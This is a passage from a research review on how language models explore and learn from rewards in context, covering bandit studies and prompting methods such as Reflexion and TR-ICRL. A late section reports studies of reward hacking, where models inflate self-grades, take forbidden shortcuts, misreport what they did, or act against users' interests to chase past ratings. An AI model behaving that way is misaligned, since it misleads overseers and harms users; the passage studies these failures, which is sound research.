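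Dropping the failures also works only because a correct label stays correct. In a bandit, if the record held only the wins, a button that gave a reward 40 times in 100 presses would look the same as one that gave a reward 40 times in 50.

### Reading the evidence and gathering it

A model that presses the wrong button may have misread the record, or it may have read it correctly but explored badly. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested the two skills separately. To test reading, it gave models a finished record in which each of five buttons had been pressed equally often, and asked which button had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made more mistakes when the records were longer and the averages were closer together, which partly explains their failures in the earlier bandit studies. GPT-5 mini answered correctly every time.

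The models still struggled with harder puzzles, in which the best button depended on numbers shown on a screen. The GPT-5 models beat GPT-4 models of similar size, but none beat linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to the data. Regression was expected to do well when the payouts were linear, but it also outperformed every language model tested in a text-based puzzle where they were not, despite picking the best action only about 70% of the time. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it beat GPT-5.2 on one of the linear puzzles, but the experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours, instead of a few dollars and less than five minutes.

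For the second skill, Harris and Slivkins had models suggest a few promising options from an enormous range, such as possible titles for a scientific paper's abstract. An ordinary bandit algorithm then tested the suggestions. The language models were much better at suggesting options than the baselines that didn't use a language model. This is a useful form of exploration, but it relies on the model's existing knowledge of titles, and the algorithm sets how often each one is tested.

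In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured both skills in one game. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons 2 to 15 times without earning anything, then identifies the 90% button. Up to three of the buttons may be unavailable on each press.

The researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have won with each player's presses, to separate the shortfall caused by poor presses from the shortfall caused by poor reasoning. Suppose perfect play wins 68% of games, perfect reasoning from a model's own presses wins 60%, and the model wins 50%. Then poor presses account for 8 percentage points of the shortfall and poor reasoning accounts for 10.

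Across eight models, longer reasoning cut the second kind of loss by 10.9 points on average and the first by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as the human players. All of them gathered evidence worse than the humans did, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one of the tested settings. GPT-5 without extended reasoning chose its presses almost independently of what it had seen so far.

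### What reasoning models still get wrong

People explore partly at random and partly by seeking out options they know little about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, separated the two by fitting a formula to the choices of each kind of player. The probability of choosing option k is proportional to

exp(β[Qₖ + φSₖ + ρRₖ]).

Qₖ is the option's estimated reward, Sₖ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and Rₖ is 1 if option k was the previous choice and 0 otherwise. A high β means the player makes few random choices. A positive φ means the player favours uncertain options, which is directed exploration. The last term measures the habit of repeating a choice.

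In a task with two options and ten choices, more thinking generally made the models less random and raised φ. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to think hard, exceeded the human level of directed exploration. The second task had four options whose payouts drifted over 300 choices, so a player had to keep checking options that had once looked poor. More thinking raised φ here too, but φ remained well below the human level. The human players had lower regret than both the language models and the standard bandit algorithms.

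Some models settle too early even when the chances of reward stay fixed. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model hand arithmetic questions to one of two assistants, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each of the 50 choices, the model saw how often it had used each assistant and how well each had done. Over 30 runs, the results for GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 7B split into two groups, as GPT-4's had in the button task. Some runs used the better assistant nearly every time and others hardly ever. This happened even though the prompt included the kind of summary that had been part of GPT-4's success.

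The task is hard for any player because even after 25 questions to each assistant, the worse one would have the better record about one time in five. Some wrong conclusions are unavoidable, but a few early answers don't justify sticking with one assistant for the rest of the run. UCB had the same noisy evidence and mostly converged on the better assistant. In larger tasks with several agents, telling the models to balance exploration and exploitation often produced worse results than picking assistants at random.

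Noise can't explain the failures that JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, found, because their tasks have none. In one, a model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has many moderate hills and one tall, narrow peak. In another, it searches a tree where the tempting branches start well and then stop improving. The third hides a combination of true-or-false settings that is worth many points. Each task had a simple rule for comparison. The rule for the curve spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and spends the rest near the best point found. As a share of the best possible score, the results were:

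| Task | Queries | GPT-5 | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden curve | 36 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Hidden curve | 48 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Tree | 36 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Tree | 60 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Hidden combination | 36 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Hidden combination | 48 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

These figures come from one version of each task, but tests on 50 versions showed the same overall pattern. The models tended to commit to an early success, such as the first good hill, and gained little from extra queries. Reasoning did not fix this. On the curve with 36 queries, GPT-5 mini scored 0.61 with reasoning mode and 0.85 without it.

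Splitting the queries among several independent attempts and keeping the best result raised the models' scores. JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that this can't improve on the best possible single search in their tasks, so the gain suggests that the models' single searches were poor. Replacing the history with a summary from time to time also helped.

### The names of the options and the sign of the reward

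UCB's input is only numbers, whereas a language model's prompt also includes the names of its options. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) varied those names in *Semantic Bandits*, using a task with three options. In the main comparison, the options gave fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each one once was enough to find the best. They measured regret on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst.

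When the options had meaningless names, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had about the same regret as UCB, roughly 0.15. When the worst option was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story in the prompt. OLMo 3.1 32B reached 1.00 in a clothing-recommendation story, meaning it chose the worst option every time. Most of the misleading names had little effect on Gemini, but its regret rose to 0.56 when the clothing names suggested the wrong item for the user.

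All three rewards in this comparison were positive, so a model that picked the worst option first still gained 25, with no obvious sign that another option was better. When the researchers shifted the rewards to −25, −50 and −75, the models explored much more, although the gaps between the options were the same. Austin and colleagues think the models compare each reward with the range they learned from their training text, where a negative number usually means something went wrong.

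These results make studies harder to compare, because a language model can do well on a bandit about clothes and badly on one about coded buttons, even if the two problems are mathematically the same. Helpful names cut regret below UCB's level in many cases, which shows that the models can use their knowledge to avoid unnecessary exploration. But when that knowledge is wrong, they may also skip exploration they need.

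### Testing too much and testing too little

By October 2026, some models were also failing in the opposite direction. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) simulated a laboratory searching for a good protein variant among 160,000 candidates, each named by four letters. The model orders four measurements in each of 15 rounds, then names its final choice. Each measurement has a random error, typically about 7% of the true value, so a high reading may be luck. The model can use a measurement to test a new candidate or re-test an old one.

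The candidates came from an artificial landscape and from real data on two proteins, with the letters scrambled so that models could not answer from memory. The simple rule in this table re-tests its best candidate a set number of times per round and otherwise tries changing one of its letters. The highest possible value is 8.76 in both cases:

| | Artificial: re-tests | Artificial: value of final choice | Protein GB1: re-tests | Protein GB1: value of final choice |
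|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Three models used most of their measurements to re-test candidates. In the GB1 task, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 2.4 different candidates per campaign of 60 measurements. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little on the artificial landscape, where it often chose a winner based on one reading that was high by chance. GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the simple rule on GB1, though its lead is uncertain. The rule had an advantage because Karim and Keon tuned its number of re-tests after the runs.

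They then looked for the cause of the heavy re-testing. A running summary of all the readings changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points, so the models had not simply lost track of their results. A list of untried candidates reduced re-testing in all three models and greatly improved the final choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 on GB1. These models had run out of new candidates that seemed worth trying, because most random candidates don't work at all and the program rejects orders for them. The models that suggested good titles for Harris and Slivkins could use the meaning of words, which scrambled letters don't have.

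The models in this experiment had no tools, and their only memory was the history in the prompt. This setup isolates the models' own decision-making, but a practical system could choose actions by running UCB or a similar algorithm in code.

### Whether varied output counts as exploration

Standard training may be part of the problem, because rewarding a model for finishing tasks can apparently teach it to explore less. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much of a simulated text world a model discovers when it has no task to complete. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of the important places, objects and states on average, but only 18.8% after reinforcement learning on tasks in such worlds.

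A common remedy is to make the output more varied, with a higher temperature or many parallel attempts. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that varied output is not the same as investigation. They compare two agents that study a new material. The first generates varied hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. The second predicts how each possible experiment would turn out under each hypothesis, and runs the one that would best distinguish between the hypotheses. If an experiment has a 50% chance of success under both of two hypotheses, its result can't help the agent choose between them. An experiment with a 90% chance under one and 10% under the other is much more informative.

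According to Amayuelas and colleagues, a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions through interaction, choose actions that it expects will improve them, and retain what it learns beyond the context window. In an open-ended setting, it must also choose its own questions. They conclude that current language-model agents explore "stochastically" because new experience changes only the input to a fixed network.

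This description fits the label-learning experiments well, since their variety came from a high temperature or a random choice of examples. It fits o3-mini less well, because the model favoured uncertain options more strongly than people did in Zhang and colleagues' two-option task. Fixed weights also do not rule out learning from interaction, since the small transformers that carry out temporal-difference updates improve their predictions within a single forward pass. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether computation within the context could meet some of their conditions. For systems whose workings are hidden, they say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. Their fourth condition excludes any agent that keeps all its knowledge in the context window, even one that always chooses the most informative experiment.

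## How do prompting methods use past attempts to improve later ones?

Prompting methods differ mainly in what they carry over from each attempt into later prompts. In-context policy iteration keeps recorded steps, which the model uses to simulate the result of each action. Reflexion keeps written lessons. Song and colleagues keep the attempts with their scores. TR-ICRL keeps attempts at similar questions, which a vote marks right or wrong. All four methods raised scores on at least some tasks without changing the model's weights, though Song and colleagues' method tied or lost a few of their own comparisons while winning most. All four can go wrong when the reward poorly reflects what the user wants.

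### In-context policy iteration: simulate, then act

Policy iteration is a standard reinforcement learning procedure. It estimates how much reward each action leads to under the current policy, switches to the better actions, and repeats. Brooks and colleagues get the estimates from a frozen language model:

1. A program stores every step the agent takes, with its reward and whether the episode ended.
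2. Before each real move, the program picks one possible action and prompts the model with stored steps in which the agent took it. The model predicts whether the episode will end, what the reward will be and what state comes next.
3. The model chooses the next simulated action, with recent trajectories in the prompt as examples. The predictions and choices continue until the model predicts the end of the episode.
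4. The program adds up the discounted rewards of the simulated episode. The total is its estimate of the first action's value.
5. The program does the same for the other actions, plays the one with the highest value, and stores the result.

In the simplest of the six tasks, the agent moves along a chain of eight squares, numbered 0 to 7, and earns 1 if it chooses "try goal" on square 4. Suppose that it is on square 2, that the discount factor is 0.8, and that the model plays well after the first simulated move. The three values are then

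- right: 0.8² = 0.64
- left: 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41
- try goal: 0

so the agent goes right. Going left is worth less because the agent has to spend two extra moves getting back.

In-context policy iteration can build on its own improvements because better moves produce better trajectories, which then serve as examples for later simulations. In a small shooting game, the agent first learned to hit one alien and then both. A comparison version that acted at random until it had three successes to imitate had reached only one or two successes by the end of training. In-context policy iteration was the only method tested that learned a good policy in all six tasks. The other methods included ordinary Q-learning and a version that looked up past steps instead of using the model to predict new ones.

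In this method, the language model supplies predictions and the program handles everything else, including balancing the examples in each prompt so that rare events, such as the end of an episode, are still represented. On the harder tasks, the model could not predict reliably without hints, which Brooks and colleagues wrote into the prompt format. The hint in the chain task marks whether the current square is the goal, which leaves the agent much less to learn. Brooks and colleagues call their results "quite modest" and say that Codex's ability to predict limited them to small tasks. Small errors add up in a long simulation. If each step were right 95% of the time, eight steps in a row would all be right only 66% of the time.

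### Reflexion: write down a lesson

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, replace simulation with advice that the model writes for itself:

1. The model attempts the task, with any earlier lessons in its prompt.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. Depending on the task, it is an answer key, a simple rule, a set of tests or another copy of a language model.
3. If the attempt failed, the model reads it, along with the score and the earlier lessons, and writes down what went wrong and what to do differently.
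4. The program adds this lesson to a memory that holds the last one to three.
5. The task starts again from the beginning.

In one of their examples, from a set of text-based household tasks called ALFWorld, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on the first desk, picked up the mug, then went to the second desk and tried to use the lamp there. The only feedback was that it had failed. In its reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on the first desk, and its next attempt succeeded. The reward could not show which action caused the failure, so the model had to work that out from its own transcript.

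With Reflexion, the agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 consecutive trials. Without it, the agent stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. On 100 questions that require several Wikipedia searches, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%. The model learned from an answer key whether it was right and retried only the questions it had failed, so accuracy could not fall. Even with retries, the versions without reflection never solved a question they had failed the first time. Shinn and colleagues also ran a related test in which the model received the relevant text. Keeping the latest attempt in the prompt and adding a written reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points over keeping the attempt alone.

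For programming, the evaluator is a set of up to six tests that the model writes itself. The results depended on how good those tests were:

| Python benchmark | GPT-4, one attempt | GPT-4 with Reflexion | Wrong programs among those that passed the model's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% |
| MBPP | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% |

The loop stops as soon as a program passes the tests, so a wrong program that passes becomes the final answer. On 50 hard Rust problems, tests and reflection together raised accuracy from 60% to 68%. Tests alone left it at 60%. Reflection without tests lowered it to 52% because the model kept editing programs that were already correct.

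Reflexion also failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy what a customer describes. Shinn and colleagues tested it on 100 requests and stopped after four attempts at each because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections weren't useful. They concluded that Reflexion can't solve tasks that need a lot of varied exploration. Prompted models also struggled with exploration in bandit problems.

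### Song and colleagues: keep every attempt and its score

Reflexion's lessons are only as good as the model's explanation of its failure. Song and colleagues leave the explanation out and use raw-trajectory prompting:

1. The program gives the model the task, all the earlier attempts and rewards that fit in the context, and a short instruction on how to use them.
2. The model answers.
3. A reward function scores the answer, either as a whole or step by step.
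4. The program labels each score "Reward" and adds it to the buffer with the answer.

ICRL Preset alternates between two instructions. On even-numbered attempts, the model is told to explore by giving a response completely different from all the earlier ones. On odd-numbered attempts, it is told to exploit the record of earlier attempts by aiming for a higher reward. A second version, ICRL Autonomous, describes both options every time and lets the model choose. ICRL Preset did slightly better, and it removes a choice that prompted models often make badly.

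In Game of 24, the model has to make 24 from four numbers, using each once. Another copy of the same model scores each step: 3 if it is sure that the remaining numbers can still make 24, 1 if that is likely, and 0 if it is impossible. A sample prompt in the paper includes this failed attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13:

- 9 + 10 = 19, leaving 4, 13 and 19: reward 3
- 19 − 13 = 6, leaving 4 and 6: reward 3
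- 6 + 4 = 10: reward 0

The rewards show that only the last step was wrong. A model that repeats the first two steps and then multiplies gets 4 × 6 = 24.

The experiments covered four kinds of task, with different sources of reward:

| Task | Model | Source of the reward | Final measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, 100 problems | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 scores each step | Correct solutions |
| Creative writing, 100 problems | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 scores coherence from 1 to 10 | Preference of an automatic judge |
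| ScienceWorld, 30 text-based science experiments | GPT-4.1 mini | Points from the environment for subgoals | The same points |
| AIME and HMMT, two school mathematics competitions | Three open models, one of them in two modes | A separate reward model | Correct answers |

Three other methods serve as the main comparisons. Best-of-N makes many independent attempts and keeps the best. Self-Refine has the model criticise its own answer in words and revise it, without a numerical reward. The third is Reflexion, without its usual limit of three lessons. In Game of 24, the results after 50 trials were:

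| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| ICRL Preset | 90% |
| ICRL Autonomous | 84% |
| Best-of-N | 49% |
| Self-Refine | 47% |
| Reflexion | 44% |

GPT-4.1 solved 6% with a single short answer and 47% with a single long answer, for which the prompt told it to keep trying until it found a solution. One long answer therefore gave nearly all the benefit of 50 independent short attempts, but neither method came close to the 90% that the model reached when the prompt included its past attempts and their scores.

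### Best so far and right now

The percentages for methods with repeated attempts are best-so-far scores. After k attempts with scores r₁ to rₖ, the best-so-far score is the highest of them, while the current score is rₖ. If a model scores 40, 70, 55 and 60, its best-so-far scores are 40, 70, 70 and 70, even though its fourth answer is worse than its second.

Best-so-far scores can rise a long way without any learning. If a model had a 6% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, the share it had solved at least once after 50 attempts would be

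1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 95%,

while its current score stayed at 6%. Best-of-N reached only 49% in the experiment, presumably because GPT-4.1 kept failing some problems in the same way. This makes best-of-N an important comparison. Song and colleagues used the true solution check to pick its best answer, so its 49% already includes everything that 50 independent guesses could achieve. The other 41 percentage points need another explanation. Variety alone doesn't seem to be enough, because a version that only told the model to try something different, without rewards, did much worse.

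The 90% is the score for the best answer so far, not for the fiftieth answer alone. In Song and colleagues' curves, the current score goes up and down as the instruction switches between exploring and exploiting. The best-so-far score matters to a user if they can recognise the best attempt. That is easy in Game of 24, where a few lines of code can check the arithmetic, but much harder with an essay.

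### Writing, science and mathematics

The creative-writing test doesn't have this problem, because Song and colleagues submitted the fiftieth answer from their own method. (For Reflexion and best-of-N, they submitted the answer with the highest reward.) The task was to write four paragraphs that end in four given, unrelated sentences. An automatic judge, adjusted for length, preferred their method's passage

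- 59.5% of the time against Reflexion
- 78.4% against a single long answer
- 86.3% against Self-Refine
- 93.8% against best-of-N

The method's lead over Reflexion is the smallest, at nearly three standard errors above an even split. Self-Refine at first matched the method on the coherence reward, but when both continued for another 50 attempts, Self-Refine's scores levelled off and then fell while the method's kept rising. Language models produced both the reward and the final judgment, so the result doesn't show how human readers would rank the passages.

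In ScienceWorld, the environment itself gives the points, up to 100 per task. The average best-so-far scores were 88 for ICRL Preset, 87 for ICRL Autonomous, 83 for Self-Refine, 75 for best-of-N and 74 for Reflexion. ICRL's lead over the other methods was larger when only the current attempt was scored, reaching about 20% after enough attempts.

The mathematics results were closer:

| Model | Test | One attempt | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Song and colleagues |
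|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | AIME | 22.54 | 43.33 | 33.33 | 46.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT | 9.14 | 16.66 | 23.33 | 33.33 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | AIME | 66.58 | 83.33 | 70.00 | 80.00 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | HMMT | 52.00 | 56.66 | 60.00 | 60.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | AIME | 17.58 | 20.00 | 23.33 | 35.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | HMMT | 8.50 | 13.33 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| Phi-4 | AIME | 20.00 | 33.33 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
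| Phi-4 | HMMT | 5.55 | 13.33 | 13.33 | 13.33 |

Self-Refine beat the method on AIME with Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. Reflexion tied with the method on HMMT with the same model and on both tests with Phi-4. Self-Refine also tied with it on HMMT with Phi-4. Nearly all the scores from repeated attempts are multiples of 3.33, which suggests that each test had 30 problems. If so, Self-Refine's win and the method's lead on AIME with ordinary Qwen3-32B were each a difference of one problem. Self-Refine also came out slightly ahead in creative writing with Phi-4, scoring 51.98 on a scale where 50 is a draw.

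The method's clearest leads in mathematics came with models that were not in thinking mode. A record of past attempts may help a thinking model less, because the model can already try several approaches and criticise them within a single answer. But the table includes only one thinking model, and the method still beat a single attempt by 8 and 13 points with that model.

### TR-ICRL: estimate the reward by voting

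All these loops need some source of reward, and a new question often comes without an answer key or a score. Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *TR-ICRL*, get a reward from agreement between the model's own answers. They also change what the model practises on. Instead of repeating the target question, it first works through similar questions whose answers nobody has supplied:

1. A search program finds the most similar questions in a collection without answers. In the experiments, this is the rest of the test set.
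2. The model answers the first of these questions in eight parallel conversations.
3. The most common of the eight answers becomes the provisional correct answer.
4. In each conversation, a message tells the model that its answer was correct if it matches the provisional answer, and wrong otherwise.
5. The model writes feedback on its own reasoning, and the conversation continues with the next similar question.
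6. After up to ten such questions, the model answers the target question in all eight conversations, and the most common answer wins.

With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 7.9% to 18.8% on AIME 2024 and from 34.8% to 55.3% on AMC, another school competition. With Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 13.2% to 18.0% on a hard set of medical questions. Jiang and colleagues describe the AIME gain as 137.59%, a relative increase equal to about 11 percentage points.

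Some of the gain probably comes from voting alone. The provisional answers on AIME 2024 were right 16.6% of the time, about twice the accuracy of a single answer and not far below the final 18.8%. The comparison is rough because these votes were on the practice questions and some came after earlier feedback. A baseline that voted on the target question without any practice would show how much of the gain comes from voting.

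The rewards were right 71.7% of the time on AIME 2024, much more often than the provisional answers. Jiang and colleagues call this the "lucky reward". Suppose the true answer is 204, three of the eight conversations answer 113, and the other five each give a different wrong number. The vote picks 113, so the three conversations that gave that answer are wrongly rewarded, but the other five answers are still correctly marked wrong.

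However, a reward can be accurate without being informative. If a model gets 7.9% of questions right, labeling every attempt "wrong" would be accurate 92.1% of the time but wouldn't show which attempts to imitate. Whether praise goes to right answers matters more than overall accuracy, and when the provisional answers are usually wrong, much of the praise must go to wrong answers.

Replacing the rewards with spurious ones lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy slightly, in one comparison from between 70% and 71.5% to generally below 69%, but the model still did better than without the method. The gap was larger on knowledge questions. Practice questions similar to the target helped more than random, dissimilar or off-topic ones, and the method worked best when the most similar question came last, right before the target. On some tasks accuracy fell at later steps, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AMC was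 below its starting level after six and ten practice questions. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to distraction from a long and sometimes contradictory history.

### What each loop costs

The number of calls to the model differs greatly between methods:

| Method | Calls to the model | What later prompts include |
|---|---|---|
| In-context policy iteration | Four per simulated step, for every possible action | A selection of stored steps |
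| Reflexion | One attempt and one reflection, plus any calls for evaluation | Up to three lessons |
| Song and colleagues | One attempt, plus any calls for scoring | All attempts that fit |
| TR-ICRL | 16 per practice question, then eight for the target | All practice questions, answers and feedback in that conversation |

The entries for Reflexion and Song and colleagues' method are for tasks that take a single answer. In a game like ALFWorld, every action needs its own call. In-context policy iteration needs the most calls per decision. With three actions and simulations of eight steps, choosing one move takes 3 × 8 × 4 = 96 calls.

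Keeping raw attempts needs fewer calls but a lot of reading. If each attempt is L tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), the model rereads

L × K(K − 1)/2

tokens of old attempts over K attempts. With 50 attempts of 300 tokens, that is 367,500 tokens read for 15,000 written. If Reflexion kept three lessons of 100 tokens each, the model would read them twice per attempt, once to attempt the task and once to reflect. That makes at most 30,000 tokens of lessons, plus 15,000 for rereading each attempt once. It would also have to write the lessons, and providers usually charge more for writing than for reading. In these examples the raw record still means about eight times as much reading, and the gap grows with the number of attempts.

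Song and colleagues also compared the methods at equal dollar cost in ScienceWorld, where theirs made better use of a larger budget. They say that in mathematics, their numerical rewards took about a thousandth of the computation that the other methods spent on written feedback, and those methods had nearly twice the budget for it. This comparison favours numerical rewards only where scoring takes little computation. In Game of 24, GPT-4.1 does the scoring, and if each of the three steps takes a separate call, 50 attempts need about 200 calls per problem.

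When Jiang and colleagues gave each method the same number of tokens, the ranking depended on the test:

| Method | MATH500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| TR-ICRL, one practice question | 71.00% | 53.01% |
| Best-of-N, 16 attempts | 69.60% | 43.37% |
| Reflexion | 66.60% | 55.42% |
| Self-Refine, 8 rounds | 61.20% | 42.17% |

AMC has 83 problems, so Reflexion's lead there is two problems. Jiang and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-7B with one practice question beat the ten times larger Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, by 71.0% to 62.1%, using similar compute. But they had the larger model generate two answers and take a majority vote. When the two answers differ, the vote is tied and one is chosen at random, so the second answer doubles the compute without raising the expected accuracy.

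### When the model grades its own work

A model that scores its own attempts may miss the same flaws when judging as it did when writing. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 real college application essays. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model scored the essay and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. Human annotators, three per essay, then scored every version using the same written criteria, without seeing the conversation or the other versions.

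With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, and by the last version the humans thought the essays were getting worse. The humans and the judge agreed on steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. On ideas, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or later fell. With GPT-4, the judge was also too generous, but the human scores recovered in the later versions.

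The judge's scores depended heavily on how much of the conversation it saw. A second copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation appeared when the writer and the judge saw the same number of previous rounds, and it grew when both saw three rounds instead of one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the inflation was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way.

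This suggests a simple precaution: keeping earlier attempts out of the judge's prompt, as Song and colleagues already do. Their creative-writing judge gets the new passage and a fixed reference text, and their Game of 24 judge gets one step. But the writer still gets every score, so it can learn what the judge scores highly, and a separate prompt won't remove a preference that both copies of the model have from training. Self-grading is also easier in Game of 24, because checking whether two numbers can make 24 is simpler than finding a solution.

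### When the reward misses the goal

Even an accurate score may measure the wrong thing. In one of Song and colleagues' sample attempts in ScienceWorld, the agent had to change the state of some water. It earned 71 of 100 points, 66 of them for focusing on the water, but failed the task. An agent that learned only from this record would learn to focus on the water.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) measured such gaps in small text worlds where the agent sees one reward and a second, hidden score measures what the designers want. In one world, GPT-5 mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score because it took a shortcut that the designers wanted it to avoid. These tests don't measure learning from earlier episodes, but they show how far apart the two scores can be before any such learning begins.

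McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested what happens when a frozen model learns from a flawed reward. They gave four OpenAI models tasks in which honest work earned a low score and only cheating, such as misreporting what the model had done, earned a high one. After each low score, a prompt asked the model to reflect and try again with the earlier attempts still in its context. The models found ways to cheat that they rarely or never used in a single attempt, and the more capable models generally did so more often and after fewer rounds. Reflection alone did not lead any of the models to the most serious kind of cheating, changing the code that calculated the reward.

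The result shows that learning from rewards in context can lead a model to behave in ways that single attempts would not reveal. It doesn't show how common this would be in ordinary use, because McKee-Reid and colleagues built every task so that a model could not succeed honestly. Later studies have tested related effects with other tasks and models, rather than repeating the experiment.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a record of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. For example, a service agent's record might show that customers gave high ratings after refunds, and the agent might then offer a refund that nobody had asked for. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with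 the best past ratings even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. None of the models did so without the record. The researchers wrote the records by hand to contain a misleading pattern, so the figure measures how readily models follow such a pattern, not how often one arises.

A record can also mislead when every reward in it is correct. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave models a choice between solving a mathematics problem directly, which reduced the reward by 0.2, and using a coding tool, which reduced it by 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. On easy problems that the model can solve either way, skipping the tool earns 0.5 more. On hard problems, using the tool increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

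The researchers gave the models experience on easy problems only, then tested them on hard ones. After five rounds, Qwen3-4B's use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 45.2% to 24.8%, and its accuracy from 54.8% to 50.3%. Two versions that the researchers had first trained to use the tool were more accurate than the original model at the start (62.4% and 59.2%) but less accurate after five rounds (49.0% and 45.2%).

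## Does the reward in the prompt cause the improvement?

The reward causes much of the improvement in some tasks and little of it in others. When only the rewards show which action is right, scrambling or removing them eliminates much or all of the gain, at least in capable models. When past attempts are useful in themselves, as in programming, a model can improve about as much with false rewards as with true ones. Song and colleagues argue that language models learn from the reward, while Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* that the models mostly imitate the attempts.

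### What reversed rewards should do

A model that learns from the reward imitates high-scoring attempts and avoids low-scoring ones. But a model that ignores the scores can still improve, because the attempts show what an answer looks like and supply pieces to reuse.

Suppose three earlier programs passed 90%, 50% and 20% of their tests. Replacing each score r with 1 − r labels them 10%, 50% and 80%. A model that learns from the reward should then imitate the worst program and do worse than it would with no scores, while a model that treats the programs only as examples should do as well as it did with the original scores. Random scores are a milder test because they mislead the model only some of the time.

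Reversing the rewards is informative only if the attempts in the record differ in quality. If all three programs had failed every test, the reversed record would label each of them 100%, so the labels could not lead the model to prefer a worse program over a better one. A model may also both imitate past attempts and learn from their rewards, so the size of the reward's effect matters as well as its direction.

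### The evidence for learning from the reward

Song and colleagues altered their method in three ways in Game of 24, creative writing and ScienceWorld:

- They set every reward to 0.
- They kept only the last three attempts in the prompt.
- They removed the rewards and told the model only to give a different answer each time.

Performance dropped in each case. It did not drop when the rewards were kept and the model was told to aim for a higher one on every attempt, instead of alternating between seeking a higher reward and exploring.

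None of these changes isolates the effect of the reward. When every reward is set to zero, the prompt still contains rewards, and some are false. In Game of 24, a 0 means that the remaining numbers cannot make 24, so even the model's good first steps are marked as dead ends. That could lower performance even if the model learned little from true scores. The short record shows that older attempts help, but they could help simply by letting the model avoid repeating itself. The third change removes both the rewards and the instruction to aim for a higher reward, so either removal could explain the drop. Song and colleagues did not test reversed rewards.

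The main curves also show the best score so far, which tends to be higher when attempts vary more, even if their average is the same. True rewards could therefore raise these curves just by making the attempts more varied. Song and colleagues plot the average scores in an appendix.

A stronger test used abstracts the model could not have memorised. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and tried to reconstruct their abstracts. The reward was ROUGE recall, roughly the share of the real abstract's words that appear in the model's version. The model reached 0.59 over 200 attempts. The best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44, Self-Refine 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46.

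This is Song and colleagues' best evidence, because the scores give the model information about the real abstract that its own attempts do not. But recall does not penalise length. For a real abstract of 150 words, a score of 0.44 means 66 matching words and 0.59 means about 89. A longer answer full of likely technical terms could supply the extra 23 matches. The model may have learned from the scores that longer answers do better, which would still be learning from the reward. Its answers may also have grown longer because its earlier ones were in the prompt. A run with false rewards would help to tell these explanations apart, but the paper describes no such run for this task, and no limit on length.

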